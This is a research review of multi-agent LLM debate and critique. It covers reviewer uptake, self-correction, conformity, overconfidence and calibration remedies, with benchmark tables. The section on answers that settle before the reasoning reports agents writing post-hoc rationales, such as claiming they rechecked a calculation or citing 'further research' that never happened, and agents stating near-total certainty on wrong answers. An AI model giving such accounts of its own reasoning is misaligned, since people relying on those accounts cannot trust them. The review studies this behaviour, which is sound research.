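Work on critique began with single models. In Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a model writes feedback on its own output and then revises it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recounts two 2024 studies that cast doubt on such methods. In one, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made it worse. The other, a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, found no successful self-correction from a prompted model's own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. Similarly, the self-checking agent in the original debate experiments did worse on MMLU after checking its work.

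One reason may be that models treat their own text differently from other text. Tsui later tested 14 open models without extended reasoning and found that they often failed to correct an error in their own output but did correct the same error when it came from outside. According to *Cross-Context Review*, the average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%. This is a good reason to give the review to another agent, or to the same model in a fresh context. Researchers also began to train agents for the job, as in MALT, a 2024 system that trains a generator, a verifier and a refiner together.

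Separate reviewers can help only if the agent that writes the answer uses their critiques. Most studies measured how good the reviewer or the final answer was, but not how the agent used the critiques.

### A precise reviewer and an executor that ignores it

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, measured all three steps on 4,181 competition problems from Omni-MATH, a benchmark with ten difficulty levels. Every agent was a copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They compared four designs:

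- One agent answers once.
- One agent answers and retries after each failure.
- A planner, an executor and a reviewer work in a pipeline. The reviewer's comments reach the executor in a separate advice field.
- Three peers hold an open discussion around a shared candidate answer, and all three must approve it before the group submits it.

An evaluator with the correct answer marks each submission. The last three designs allow up to three submissions, with a hint after each failure, so their final accuracy partly reflects outside help. The agents make their first submission before any verdict, so its accuracy is a better measure of what they achieve by themselves.

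| Design | Right at first submission | Right in the end | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,000 |
| One agent with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,000 |
| Reviewer pipeline | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,000 |
| Open discussion | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,000 |

The multi-agent designs helped most on hard problems. On the two easiest levels, their final accuracy was at most about two points higher than the retrying agent's. On levels 6 to 9, the pipeline scored about 10 to 16 points higher than the retrying agent, and open discussion about 14 to 20 points higher.

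The systems behind these gains also used more tokens. Open discussion used nearly 13 times as many as the single agent with retries, enough for about 33 single answers, and Yang and colleagues did not test a vote among that many answers. Moving from one answer to retries took 135,000 tokens for each additional problem solved, while moving from retries to open discussion took about 5.5 million. The comparison between the two multi-agent designs is fairer, although open discussion still used 50% more tokens than the pipeline.

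The next table is about the critiques. Precision is the share of objections that concern a wrong answer, and recall is the share of wrong answers that receive an objection.

| | Pipeline | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.861 | 0.644 |
| Recall | 0.754 | 0.872 |
| Uptake of correct critiques | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Correct critiques followed by a right answer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| False alarms after which the answer stayed right | 92.1% | 70.8% |

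The pipeline performed worse than the other system, even though its reviewer was right more often when it objected. The executor kept its answer after two thirds of the reviewer's correct objections. In one run, the reviewer wrote out a corrected final answer and the pipeline still submitted the old one.

The repair rate was 5.6 times as high in the discussion as in the pipeline. If the uptake and repair rates cover the same critiques, as their definitions suggest, then higher uptake in the discussion accounts for a factor of 2.8. The remaining factor of about 2 comes from how often changed answers became right, which was about 31% of the time in the discussion and 15% in the pipeline.

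These figures count a critique as correct if the answer under review was wrong, whatever reason the critic gave. A critique that rejected 560 because the reviewer had miscounted the diamonds would still count as correct. The executor may therefore have been right to ignore some of these critiques, and in some of the failed repairs it may have faithfully followed bad advice.

The rules of each design also affect how often critique changes an answer. In the discussion, peers can replace a rejected answer, and all three must approve an answer before the group can submit it. The pipeline's executor can keep its answer despite the advice. This also protects it from mistaken criticism, which changed far fewer right answers in the pipeline than in the discussion.

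### Attempts to raise uptake

If low uptake limits the pipeline's accuracy, raising uptake should improve it. Yang and colleagues first required the executor to begin with a sentence acknowledging what the reviewer had noted. Uptake fell to 17.5% or 20.0% (the published figures conflict), and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could satisfy the instruction by writing the sentence without changing its answer. Phrases like "I acknowledge that the reviewer noted" are therefore poor evidence that an agent used the review.

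Yang and colleagues then put the reviewer's comments directly into the executor's main context, next to the current answer. Final accuracy rose to 86.3%, while measured uptake was 22.7% or 24.7%, lower than in the ordinary pipeline but higher than in the version with the forced acknowledgment. They suggest that the change helped agents solve some problems earlier, so those problems never produced a critique to count. That may be right, but it means the experiment can't show that higher uptake caused the gain. Extra rounds of review inside the pipeline also brought final accuracy to 86.3%, using about 557,000 tokens per problem.

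A count over whole attempts is less favourable to critique as the explanation. During review, the pipeline corrected 11.0% of the answers that started wrong and spoiled 3.5% of those that started right. The discussion corrected 25.7% and spoiled 6.5%. The net gains were close, at 5.8 and 6.7 percentage points. If x is the share of answers that were right before review, then

net gain = (1 − x) × share corrected − x × share spoiled

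Solving for x gives about 36% for the pipeline and 59% for the discussion, so the discussion's answers were much better before the review started. Part of this difference comes from retries, because the pipeline failed more often at first and so made more second attempts at hard problems. But the discussion also had a better way of choosing a starting answer. All three peers reported their confidence before each turn, and a candidate from the most confident peer could become the shared answer. Picking the best of three proposals can raise accuracy without any critique.

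A smaller replication used Google's Gemma 3 27B on 835 of the problems. The gap in uptake was even wider, at 74.2% for the discussion and 9.2% for the pipeline, but the ranking changed. The pipeline ended at 65.6% and the single agent with retries at 60.5%, while the discussion, despite its higher uptake, came last at 58.7%. At first submission the discussion scored 38.3%, about four points below one agent answering alone, after using 130 model calls per problem compared with the single agent's seven.

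### Does the content of a critique matter?

When an answer improves after a critique, the improvement may come from the second attempt rather than the critique. The simplest control is to have the agent rewrite its answer without a critique. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, ran this control with Llama-3-8B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. An AI judge marked whether each answer was both truthful and informative.

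| Method | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|
| First answer | 61.0% |
| Critique, then revision | 73.5% |
| Rewrite without critique | 73.5% |
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 73.0% |

Writing the critique had no measurable effect. With 200 questions, an effect of a few points in either direction could easily go unnoticed, but the critique clearly did not produce most of the 12.5-point gain. A single answer with step-by-step reasoning did about as well, so the second pass was not needed either.

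In a larger run by Sun, on all 817 TruthfulQA questions, a differently worded self-critique prompt raised the score by 3.1 points. The first answers were limited to 128 tokens and the revisions to 256, and 595 of the first answers stopped mid-sentence, compared with 99 of the revisions. When GPT-6 Astra judged the same texts, the score fell by 3.9 points instead. The two judges disagreed mainly about revisions that were longer than the original answer. Some of the apparent self-correction may therefore come from a judge favoring longer, finished text.

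Other controls give different results. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) added an explicit self-critique stage to a method that refines its own answers, and scores rose in most settings. With the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 58.0% on MATH500, or 12 more problems out of 500. On the AIME 2025 competition, it rose from 0% to 6.67%, or two problems out of 30. Gains were smaller for a stronger model.

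Giving an agent a placebo critique is a stricter test than giving it no critique, because the agent still receives text that looks like a critique. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) describes a preregistered test of this kind, in which small code-writing models tried to repair their own programs. Some received real information about their errors, and others received text of the same form without the matching content. The researchers concluded that the changes they saw depended on the form of the text, since the placebo could produce them too.

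The content of a critique matters more when the critic knows something that the writer doesn't. *CriticGEC* (2026) trains a critic to find grammatical errors in Chinese sentences. The critic's full written critiques raised a model's correction score from 19.03 to 46.44 out of 100, on a measure that penalises wrong corrections more than missed ones. An untrained critic lowered the score. When the trained critic could only say that an answer was incorrect and ask for another try, the model found slightly more errors but made many more wrong corrections. The improvement clearly came from the explanations, but this critic had gained knowledge of the task through training, whereas most debating agents are copies of the model they criticise, without such training.

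Agents can also take up critique on tasks where nobody can check the result. Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, studied a system that proposes biological explanations for unexpected experimental findings. A critic agent challenges each explanation and a proposer agent revises it. An AI judge classified 332 individual demands from the critics, labeling 61% as conceded by the proposer and only 3% as dropped.

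To measure how much critique changed the results, Byun and colleagues ran the system from the same starting explanations with zero, one or five rounds of critique. They counted how often matched explanations described different biological mechanisms, then subtracted how often this happened between two runs of the same setting. The first round of critique changed the mechanism 34.5 percentage points more often than that baseline, and going from one round to five added 1.3 points.

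High uptake alone is weak evidence of quality. Repeated runs always ended with the same mechanisms when there was no critique, but after one round of critique, 58% to 76% of matched explanations differed between runs. If critique steered the system towards the best-supported explanation, repeated runs should agree more often than that. The study covers only four findings, and nobody knows which explanations are true, so the revisions could still be improvements.

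### Answers that settle before the reasoning begins

None of these experiments shows when an agent changes its mind. Its written reply usually describes it reading the other answers, reworking the problem, finding a mistake and then updating its answer. Batra and colleagues tested whether these steps really happen in that order.

Each debate was among three copies of the same model. The experiment used 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety, and three open models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. For every reply in which an agent changed its answer, in both the debates and the reflection control, the researchers gave the agent the same input again but made it choose an option before writing any reasoning. If this forced answer matches its changed answer, the change was already predictable from what the agent had read.

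| Forced answer matches the eventual new answer | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |
| Qwen, after neutral filler | 62.9% | 15.6% |
| Qwen, after reasoning about another question | 52.6% | 48.0% |

In debate, about half to two thirds of agents' answer changes were in place before the agent wrote anything, while most changes in reflection were not. The same pattern appeared in 87% of the questions on which Qwen agents changed answers in both conditions, compared with 64% for Llama, so the difference is not explained only by which questions produced changes.

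The last two rows are controls. A forced answer comes after much less text than a normal one, so Batra and colleagues tested whether length alone affected the results. They replaced the missing reasoning with a neutral sentence, "Let me work through this carefully", repeated to the same length. The results barely changed, so the number of tokens before the answer doesn't explain the difference.

The other control inserted the model's reasoning about a different question from the same subject area, and the gap between debate and reflection shrank from 43 points to under 5. Batra and colleagues take this to mean that arbitrary reasoning does not preserve the effect of reading peers. But the gap narrowed mostly because the figure for reflection rose from 22% to 48%, while the figure for debate fell by about 13 points. Unrelated reasoning made the reflecting agents more likely to give their eventual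 new answer. Any stretch of reasoning may make an agent less likely to keep its previous answer, which on a question with two options means giving the other one. If so, some of the changes under reflection did not depend on reasoning about the question either.

### What this says about the written reasoning

In many debates, the reasoning that an agent writes after reading its peers is closer to an after-the-fact explanation of its change of mind than to the cause. An agent that writes "on rechecking the calculation, I see that my colleague is right" might have agreed anyway, and a reader can't tell from the transcript whether it checked anything. An early example is the two agents that credited "further research" for placing Tomas Lozano-Perez's birth in Cuba.

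The reasoning may still be useful. Around a third of Qwen's changes, and about half of the other models', did not match the forced answer, so the text written afterwards may have decided them. A model can also do useful computation while it reads. If a peer's solution exposes an arithmetic slip, the model may detect it before writing anything, and its forced answer would then reflect a real correction.

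A forced answer that matches the final one also doesn't prove that the later reasoning had no effect. The reasoning might act as a check that usually confirms the first reaction and sometimes reverses it. Reversals back to the old answer seem to have been rare, because agents that kept their answer had already given it when forced to answer in 97% to 99% of sampled cases. Testing whether the later text matters would require corrupting it and seeing whether the answer changes, which this experiment did not do.

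The test also leaves out every question with a numerical answer, because it needs a fixed list of options. Written working should matter most on those questions, since a model can more easily pick a listed option without working through the problem than produce a number such as 595.

### What moves an agent in another agent's message

Batra and colleagues also tested the effects of a peer's reasoning and final answer separately. They measured influence by the odds that an agent would choose its peer's answer over its own previous one. With Qwen, showing only the peer's final answer multiplied those odds by about 1.8, while showing the reasoning without the final answer line multiplied them by about 3.7. On the study's logarithmic scale, the reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined influence with Qwen and 60% with Gemma.

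Simple copying of answers therefore doesn't fully explain debate. However, removing the last line of a worked solution doesn't hide its answer, because the working normally reaches it anyway, so the 69% includes some influence from the answer itself. Bad reasoning can also persuade an agent, so the figure measures persuasion rather than checking.

Together with the forced answers, these results suggest a cycle in which an agent may settle on an answer as soon as it reads its peers' messages and then write reasoning to go with it. In the next round, that reasoning would be the part of its message that most influences the other agents.

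Models also give the same response more weight when it is presented as their own. When the researchers labelled a peer's response as the model's own previous answer, the odds that the model chose that response's answer rose by a factor of about 2.1 for Qwen and 3.7 for Gemma. Moving the text to another place in the prompt had almost no effect. This bias is the counterpart of the blind spot in self-correction, where models have difficulty finding errors in their own text.

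The description of a peer also affected whether models adopted its answer. Batra and colleagues introduced the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of adopting the peer's answer by 1.7 to 6.7, depending on the model. Changing the peer's status roughly doubled the odds for Gemma but made almost no difference for Qwen and Llama. All three models were less likely to adopt an answer from a professor with a poor record than from a peer with no description.

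Giving more weight to agents with better track records is sensible if the records are true. In these tests, the track record was only a phrase in the prompt, and the agents could not check it. Designers who give agents titles or reputations therefore change how much weight each argument gets, regardless of its quality.

To confirm that the influence came from reading the messages, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the peers' text. This removed all of the influence in Llama and Gemma, and 80% of it in Qwen. Most of Qwen's layers carry information from earlier text forward in a running internal state, which blocking attention doesn't prevent.

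### More agreement on wrong answers

Debate raised accuracy only slightly. Batra and colleagues compared the majority answer after three rounds of debate with the majority among the agents' first answers, leaving out questions with numerical answers. Accuracy rose from 88.0% to 89.2% with Qwen, by 1.2 points with Gemma, and from 77.3% to 77.8% with Llama, though the Llama gain could be due to chance. The debate used 12 responses per question and the vote used three, so a vote with the same budget could have included at least nine more attempts.

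Wrong consensus rose more than accuracy did. Qwen agents all gave the same wrong answer on 6.6% of questions after three rounds of reflection and on 9.8% after three rounds of debate. The figure rose from 11.8% to 19.2% for Llama and by 3.6 points for Gemma. The Qwen debating group was wrong on 10.8% of questions in total, so about nine in ten of its wrong answers were unanimous, and disagreement between agents would have alerted a user to very few of them.

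When debating groups began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, 73% to 83% of them settled on the majority's initial answer. If agents were recognising correct arguments, we would expect them to overturn the initial majority more often in debates that ended right than in those that ended wrong. Llama's groups did, overturning it in 36% of the debates that ended right and 20% of those that ended wrong. Qwen's groups showed no such difference, keeping the majority's answer in 76% of these debates whether they ended right or wrong.

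When the first majority was wrong, all three agents ended the debate agreeing on that wrong answer 76% of the time, for both Qwen and Llama. Under reflection, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama.

Longer debates did not help the agents recover their independence. The researchers extended the debate to twelve rounds on a subset of 600 questions. Among groups that had disagreed at first, 94% to 99% were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36% under reflection. Three debating agents provided 1.02 to 1.07 effective independent votes on these questions, while three reflecting agents provided 1.70 to 2.10.

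A value near 1 means that the second and third agents' agreement adds almost no evidence to the first agent's answer. This isn't bad in itself, since three agents that always converged on the right answer would never differ and so would also count as one voter. The quality of the answers has to be judged by accuracy, which had barely improved.

Most changes to the answers came early. With Qwen and Gemma, about nine in ten debating groups made no changes after the first exchange. Between rounds 6 and 11, the agents wrote about eight million tokens and their answers moved by about half a percentage point. In the terms used earlier, nearly all of those rounds were layers that added no depth.

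### Tone and position in debates about opinions

Agents in these debates gave up their positions quickly, but *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) describes agents that argued and kept theirs. Committees of two or three agents answered 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. The agents answered separately and then replied to one another. They were copies of one OpenAI model, different OpenAI models, or models from three developers.

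Before each reply, an agent received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile instruction to test the other agent's position, or no instruction about tone. It then wrote its reply, rated how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and restated its own position.

The instructions strongly affected how much agreement the agents declared. Depending on the committee, 70.7% to 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement under friendly instructions, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. An AI judge that saw neither the instructions nor the agents' ratings mostly agreed with those ratings, so the tone of the instructions had changed what the agents wrote as well as the ratings they chose.

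Qian compared each agent's first answer with its last and found the same option in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. In one exchange, two agents both completely disagreed that university matters more for boys. One challenged two of the other's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. The second agent accepted both corrections and rewrote its explanation, but kept its answer.

This example also shows why high stability need not mean stubbornness. Agents that start with the same opinion have little reason to switch, and even without a tone instruction, agents reported strong agreement in 64.7% to 92.4% of replies. The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Batra and colleagues found convergence on questions where the agents had disagreed at the start, while Qian's figures cover every question and come from more capable models.

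Qian then tested whether real opposition would change more answers. In 300 cases, one agent was privately instructed to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The other agent then reported leaning towards disagreement 76.0% of the time, compared with 25.7% in ordinary debates. It changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the intervention. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, became less willing to endorse its earlier wording. Its average rating fell to 5.54 on a seven-point scale after forced opposition and to 6.26 after an ordinary reply. So opposition had some effect on how the agent rated its reasons, even when its answer stayed the same.

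When an agent faced an objection and then reported strongly agreeing with it, it switched options every time in committees of OpenAI models and 55% of the time in mixed committees. There were only 16 to 20 such cases in each type of two-agent committee.

The study doesn't test whether debate makes answers more accurate, because survey questions about values have no correct option. It does show that the amount of argument in a transcript is a poor guide to how much the agents' answers changed. A designer can make the debate fierce or friendly by adding a sentence to the prompt and get nearly the same answers either way.

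In one of the few cases where an agent switched, its peer had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the agent had not considered. Qian suggests that agents that share one prompt rarely lack context that a peer could supply, and recommends giving them different information or tools instead of telling them to disagree, though this recommendation has not been tested.

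## Measurements of confidence before and after discussion

Debating agents often converge on a wrong answer, but an agent can adopt its peers' answer without becoming more confident in it. To find out whether agents also become more confident, researchers have to ask each one to rate its confidence numerically before and after the discussion.

### Bets on winning a debate

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each debate assigned two different models to opposite sides of one of six policy motions. Both wrote an opening speech at the same time, then a rebuttal, then a final speech. After each speech, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 that it would win. The prompt included an instruction to think of the bet as dollars.

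The researchers also ran three sets of debates between copies of the same model. In the first, the prompt said the opponent was equally capable. In the second, it also said the chance of winning was exactly 50%. In the third, it left out the odds, but each side saw the other's bets.

| Debaters | Opening bet | After rebuttal | Final bet | Both sides above 75 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
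| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copies told the odds are even | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Copies with public bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

We can tell from these bets that the debaters were overconfident without judging the debates. Each debate has one winner and one loser, so the debaters as a group win exactly half the time, and their bets should average 50. An average bet of 83.3 is therefore 33 points too high. The average opening bet was already 23 points too high.

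Prasad and Nguyen also call it logically impossible for both sides of one debate to have more than a 75% chance of winning. This is too strict as a test of a single debate, because two debaters with different information can sensibly disagree about their chances, and here each had read its own latest speech but not its opponent's. Over many debates, though, well-calibrated debaters could both bet 75 or more in at most a third of them. Whenever both sides bet 75, one of those bets loses, so bringing the win rate for such bets back up to 75% takes at least two other debates in which only one side bets that high and wins. Different models both bet 75 or more in 61.7% of debates. Copies of the same model were close to the limit, so for them the average bet is the better evidence.

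Telling the copies that the odds were even brought their average opening bet down to 50.0, though individual models ranged from 36 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 57 (GPT-4o mini). There were also no longer any debates in which both sides bet more than 75. But the average rose by almost six points after the rebuttals. The small further rise after the final speeches could be due to chance.

The experiment did not test models without an opponent. A model that wrote three speeches for its side and read no replies might have raised its bets just as much, so the rise may come from arguing a case at length rather than from debating an opponent.

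### Why a bet on winning is different from confidence in an answer

A debater has to keep its assigned side, however weak, while an agent answering a factual question can adopt another agent's answer if it looks better. The debater also predicts a verdict rather than judging what is true, so it can reasonably expect to win with a false claim if it argues well. Human debaters overestimate their chances too. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

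The arithmetic behind the bets also applies to factual questions when agents disagree. If one agent is 90% sure the answer is Spain and another is 90% sure it is Cuba, at most one is right, so together they are overconfident. If both then settle on Cuba at 90%, their answers no longer conflict, and only an answer key can show whether they are overconfident.

### Ten copies of one model

*The Cost of Consensus* measured confidence on questions with known answers. Teams of ten copies of a small model answered each question and then revised twice, in one of three conditions:

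- Debate: each agent saw the other nine agents' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning, along with its own previous answer.
- Self-correction: each agent saw only its own previous answer, which makes this a reflection control.
- Unrelated text: each agent saw reasoning that agents had written about other problems, to test whether extra text alone changes the results.

The team's answer was then decided by vote. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with larger, more awkward numbers, and MMLU-Hard consists of five difficult MMLU subjects, such as college physics and formal logic. Agreement is the average share of agents that gave the team's most common answer. All figures are percentages.

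| | One agent | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated text | Agreement, debate | Agreement, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 83.5 | 73.0 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 42.3 | 55.2 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 67.6 | 46.5 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 90.1 | 81.7 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
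| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 79.6 | 64.0 |

Self-correction beat debate in all six tests, although Llama's differences could be due to chance. Even unrelated reasoning beat debate in five of them. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction.

The MMLU-Hard results are less certain than the published significance tests suggest. The experiment used only 100 questions, and the tests appear to count three runs of them as 300 separate questions. When the researchers repeated the Qwen experiment with more randomness in the model's answers, self-correction fell from 66.7% to 60.0% and debate scored 61.7%.

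Debate made Qwen and Llama agents agree with each other much more, but it had much less effect on their stated confidence. The next table gives the average confidence after the last round and the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. The accuracy figures are for individual agents rather than the team's vote.

| | Agents right after debate | Confidence, debate | Confidence, self-correction | Gap, debate | Gap, self-correction | Gap, unrelated text |
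|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 56.1% | 97.9 | 97.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 14.4% | 98.1 | 97.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 36.9% | 89.3 | 88.1 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 59.9% | 95.1 | 93.5 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 59.0% | 98.9 | 98.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 43.8% | 84.7 | 85.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

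Average confidence after debate was within two points of the average after self-correction in every test, and it was lower for Llama on MMLU-Hard. Confidence had little room to rise because between 78.5% and 95.6% of the agents' ratings, depending on the model, were already exactly 100 before they read anything from one another.

Overconfidence was worst for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where the agents stated 98.1% confidence on average after debate but were right 14.4% of the time. After self-correction, the model stated 97.9% confidence and was right 37.3% of the time, so debate increased overconfidence almost entirely by lowering accuracy. Ministral agents that had a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' responses. At least one agent still had the right answer on 53% of the problems, but the agents' stated confidence was little help in finding it because nearly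 all of them claimed to be certain.

A user could have spotted this overconfidence without an answer key. On average, only 42.3% of Ministral's agents gave the most common answer, so at most that share could have been right.

The confidence gap between right and wrong answers was smaller after debate than after self-correction in all six tests. *The Cost of Consensus* attributes this to agents' tendency to conform to one another. But the gap was about as small when agents read unrelated text, and in three tests it was even smaller. Much of the effect may come from having a lot of other text in the context.

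Llama's right answers had only 1.7 points more confidence than its wrong ones in the first round, and 7.4 points more after debate on GSM-Hard. The gap grew during debate, although it ended smaller than under self-correction. Revising seems to have helped Llama tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and it helped more when agents worked alone.

### Confidence that carries over

*More Debate, Same Evidence* tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.5 Chat. Three agents with the roles of sceptic, advocate and domain expert decided whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. They judged separately in round one, then read one another's arguments and judged again. The test used 1,950 examples from six datasets.

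After reading two other agents' arguments, an agent's confidence still depended more on its earlier confidence than on whether its answer was correct. Second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with first-round confidence and 0.10 with correctness. Squaring these correlations shows that first-round confidence accounts for about 48% of the variation in second-round confidence, and correctness for 1%.

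After discussion, confidence was slightly better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with AUROC rising from 0.535 to 0.606. There was no reflection control, so the gain could have come simply from a second look. Judgments with a confidence of 60–70% were right 62.9% of the time, but those at 90–100% were right only about 58% of the time. The mix of datasets may partly explain the lower accuracy at high confidence. On one dataset, which joins four claims into one, the panel was right 50.5% of the time, about as good as guessing. If the agents were very sure of their answers there, those judgments would have lowered the accuracy of the 90–100% group.

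The second round added little new content. The typical second-round argument scored 0.068 on a measure of novelty where 0 means nothing new. Reading the earlier arguments still helped on one dataset, WiCE, where agents that could see the previous round were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% for agents that could not.

### Risk scores in intensive care

Medical records let researchers compare predictions with what happened to the patients. *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk* (Yesil, 2026) summarises one such study, posted on the preprint server medRxiv. Specialist agents estimated the risk of death for 1,607 intensive-care encounters in each of two datasets, eICU and ICU-2012, and could then revise their estimates.

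The agents revised 84% of the eICU cases and 56% of the ICU-2012 cases. The average risk score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.081 in eICU and 0.054 in ICU-2012. The revisions moved 761 cases across the threshold for predicting death, 757 of them from predicted survival to predicted death. AUROC did not clearly improve. Raising most scores by a similar amount would produce this pattern, because it moves patients across the threshold without changing how they rank by risk.

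The revised reports also looked more thorough, listing an average of 1.26 more items of supporting evidence per case in eICU than reports from a simpler system that took a fixed vote. But they acknowledged counterevidence less often, by 21.6 percentage points. The revising system took about twice as long to run as the voting system on eICU and about 1.5 times as long on ICU-2012.

However, a risk score differs from confidence in an answer. An agent that raises its estimate of a patient's risk of death from 0.30 to 0.38 has become less sure that the patient will survive. The title of Yesil's article says that the system overestimates risk, but the article doesn't compare the scores with the share of patients who died. If the first estimates were too low, raising them could have improved calibration. The evidence is stronger that the shift was one-sided and didn't help to identify the patients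 at greatest risk.

### Correcting and combining confidence

One remedy is to train agents to state their confidence more accurately, as Zhu and colleagues do so that confident answers can count for more in a debate. This requires questions with known answers and the ability to change the model, which users of commercial models often lack. An alternative that takes less computation is to correct the stated confidence afterwards, without changing the model. If answers given with 95% confidence are right 70% of the time on a set of test questions, the system reports 70% instead.

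Elahi and colleagues correct confidence in this way and then combine it across two agents. They tested 30 pairs of open models on five sets of questions. Each agent answered alone, read the other's reasoning and answered again. In their gated method, an agent keeps its first answer unless the exchange raises its confidence by more than a set amount. The system then combines the two agents' final answers and their confidences.

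How well confidence ranks answers is measured by gradually removing the least confident answers and averaging the accuracy of those that remain. The table shows changes, in percentage points, relative to the better agent answering alone, using the agents' stated confidence. Accuracy here is an F1 score, which also accounts for the balance between answer categories.

| | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | VAST (opinions) | EZStance (opinions) | HatEval (hate speech) | MMLU |
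|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary debate | −4.8 | −6.0 | −8.2 | −3.3 | +4.4 |
| Accuracy, gated method | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 | +3.4 | +3.4 |
| Confidence ranking, ordinary debate | −1.5 | −2.2 | −5.1 | −8.4 | +8.4 |
| Confidence ranking, gated method | +7.6 | +7.8 | +2.7 | +1.4 | +4.0 |

The MMLU results are evidence that debate can make confidence more useful. Part of the gain comes from higher accuracy, which also raises the ranking measure, but the Brier score improved too, from 0.237 to 0.214 after correction. On the other four datasets, where the right label is often a matter of interpretation, ordinary debate lowered both accuracy and the ranking measure.

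The gated method avoided most of those losses, but on MMLU it kept only about half of debate's gain in ranking. It isn't a general way to get more answers right. Letting agents see one another's confidence made little difference when Elahi and colleagues tested a published method that does this. Accuracy changed about as much as in ordinary debate on all five sets.

The discount that Elahi and colleagues apply for repeated evidence had a median of 0.65. At that value, two agents that agree with 80% confidence each have a combined confidence of about 86%, instead of the 94% they would have if their evidence were independent. When the gated method used stated confidence, the discount cut its calibration error from 11.2 to 6.3 percentage points. Both the correction and the discount need questions with known answers that resemble the ones the system will face.

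### Withholding a decision

Another remedy is to try to identify the cases where a panel agrees on a wrong answer, so that a person can decide them. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of plausible answers instead of a single one.

Their panel consists of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. Each agent gives a probability for every option in a multiple-choice question, and the system averages the three. To set a threshold, it runs the panel on questions with known answers and records the average probability the panel gave each right answer. If there are 199 such questions and the aim is to include the right answer 95% of the time, the threshold is the tenth lowest of those probabilities.

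If the threshold is 4%, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 4%. When the panel gives the top three options 97%, 2% and 1%, only one remains and the system acts on it. With 94%, 5% and 1%, two remain and a person chooses between them. The remaining options will include the right answer at least 95% of the time on average, even if the agents are badly calibrated, provided that new questions resemble the test questions. That average is over all questions, so when only one option remains, it may be right less than 95% of the time.

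Wang and colleagues tested this on eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. The panel debated for three rounds after giving its first answers. Of 4,158 questions, it ended up unanimously right on 3,434 and unanimously wrong on 586. The method withheld 81.9% of the wrong answers and 31.9% of the right ones for human review. This cut the error rate among the unanimous answers it acted on from about 15% to 4%, but people had to review more than two right answers for every wrong one the method caught.

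The results differ greatly between subjects:

| | Average options kept, before debate | After debate | Wrong consensus withheld | Right consensus withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1.26 | 1.01 | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 2.09 | 1.27 | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Chemistry | 2.57 | 1.81 | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Health | 3.73 | 4.13 | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Law | 6.99 | 6.91 | 97.5% | 95.9% |

The method separates right from wrong consensus well in physics, but it withholds almost everything in law and catches few of the errors in maths. A version that stops the debate as soon as one option remains settled only 6.2% of law questions. Its accuracy on law was 90.0%, compared with 67.9% for stopping when the agents agree, but the higher figure covers only about 30 questions. The guarantee also doesn't apply to this version, because it uses the results to decide when to stop.

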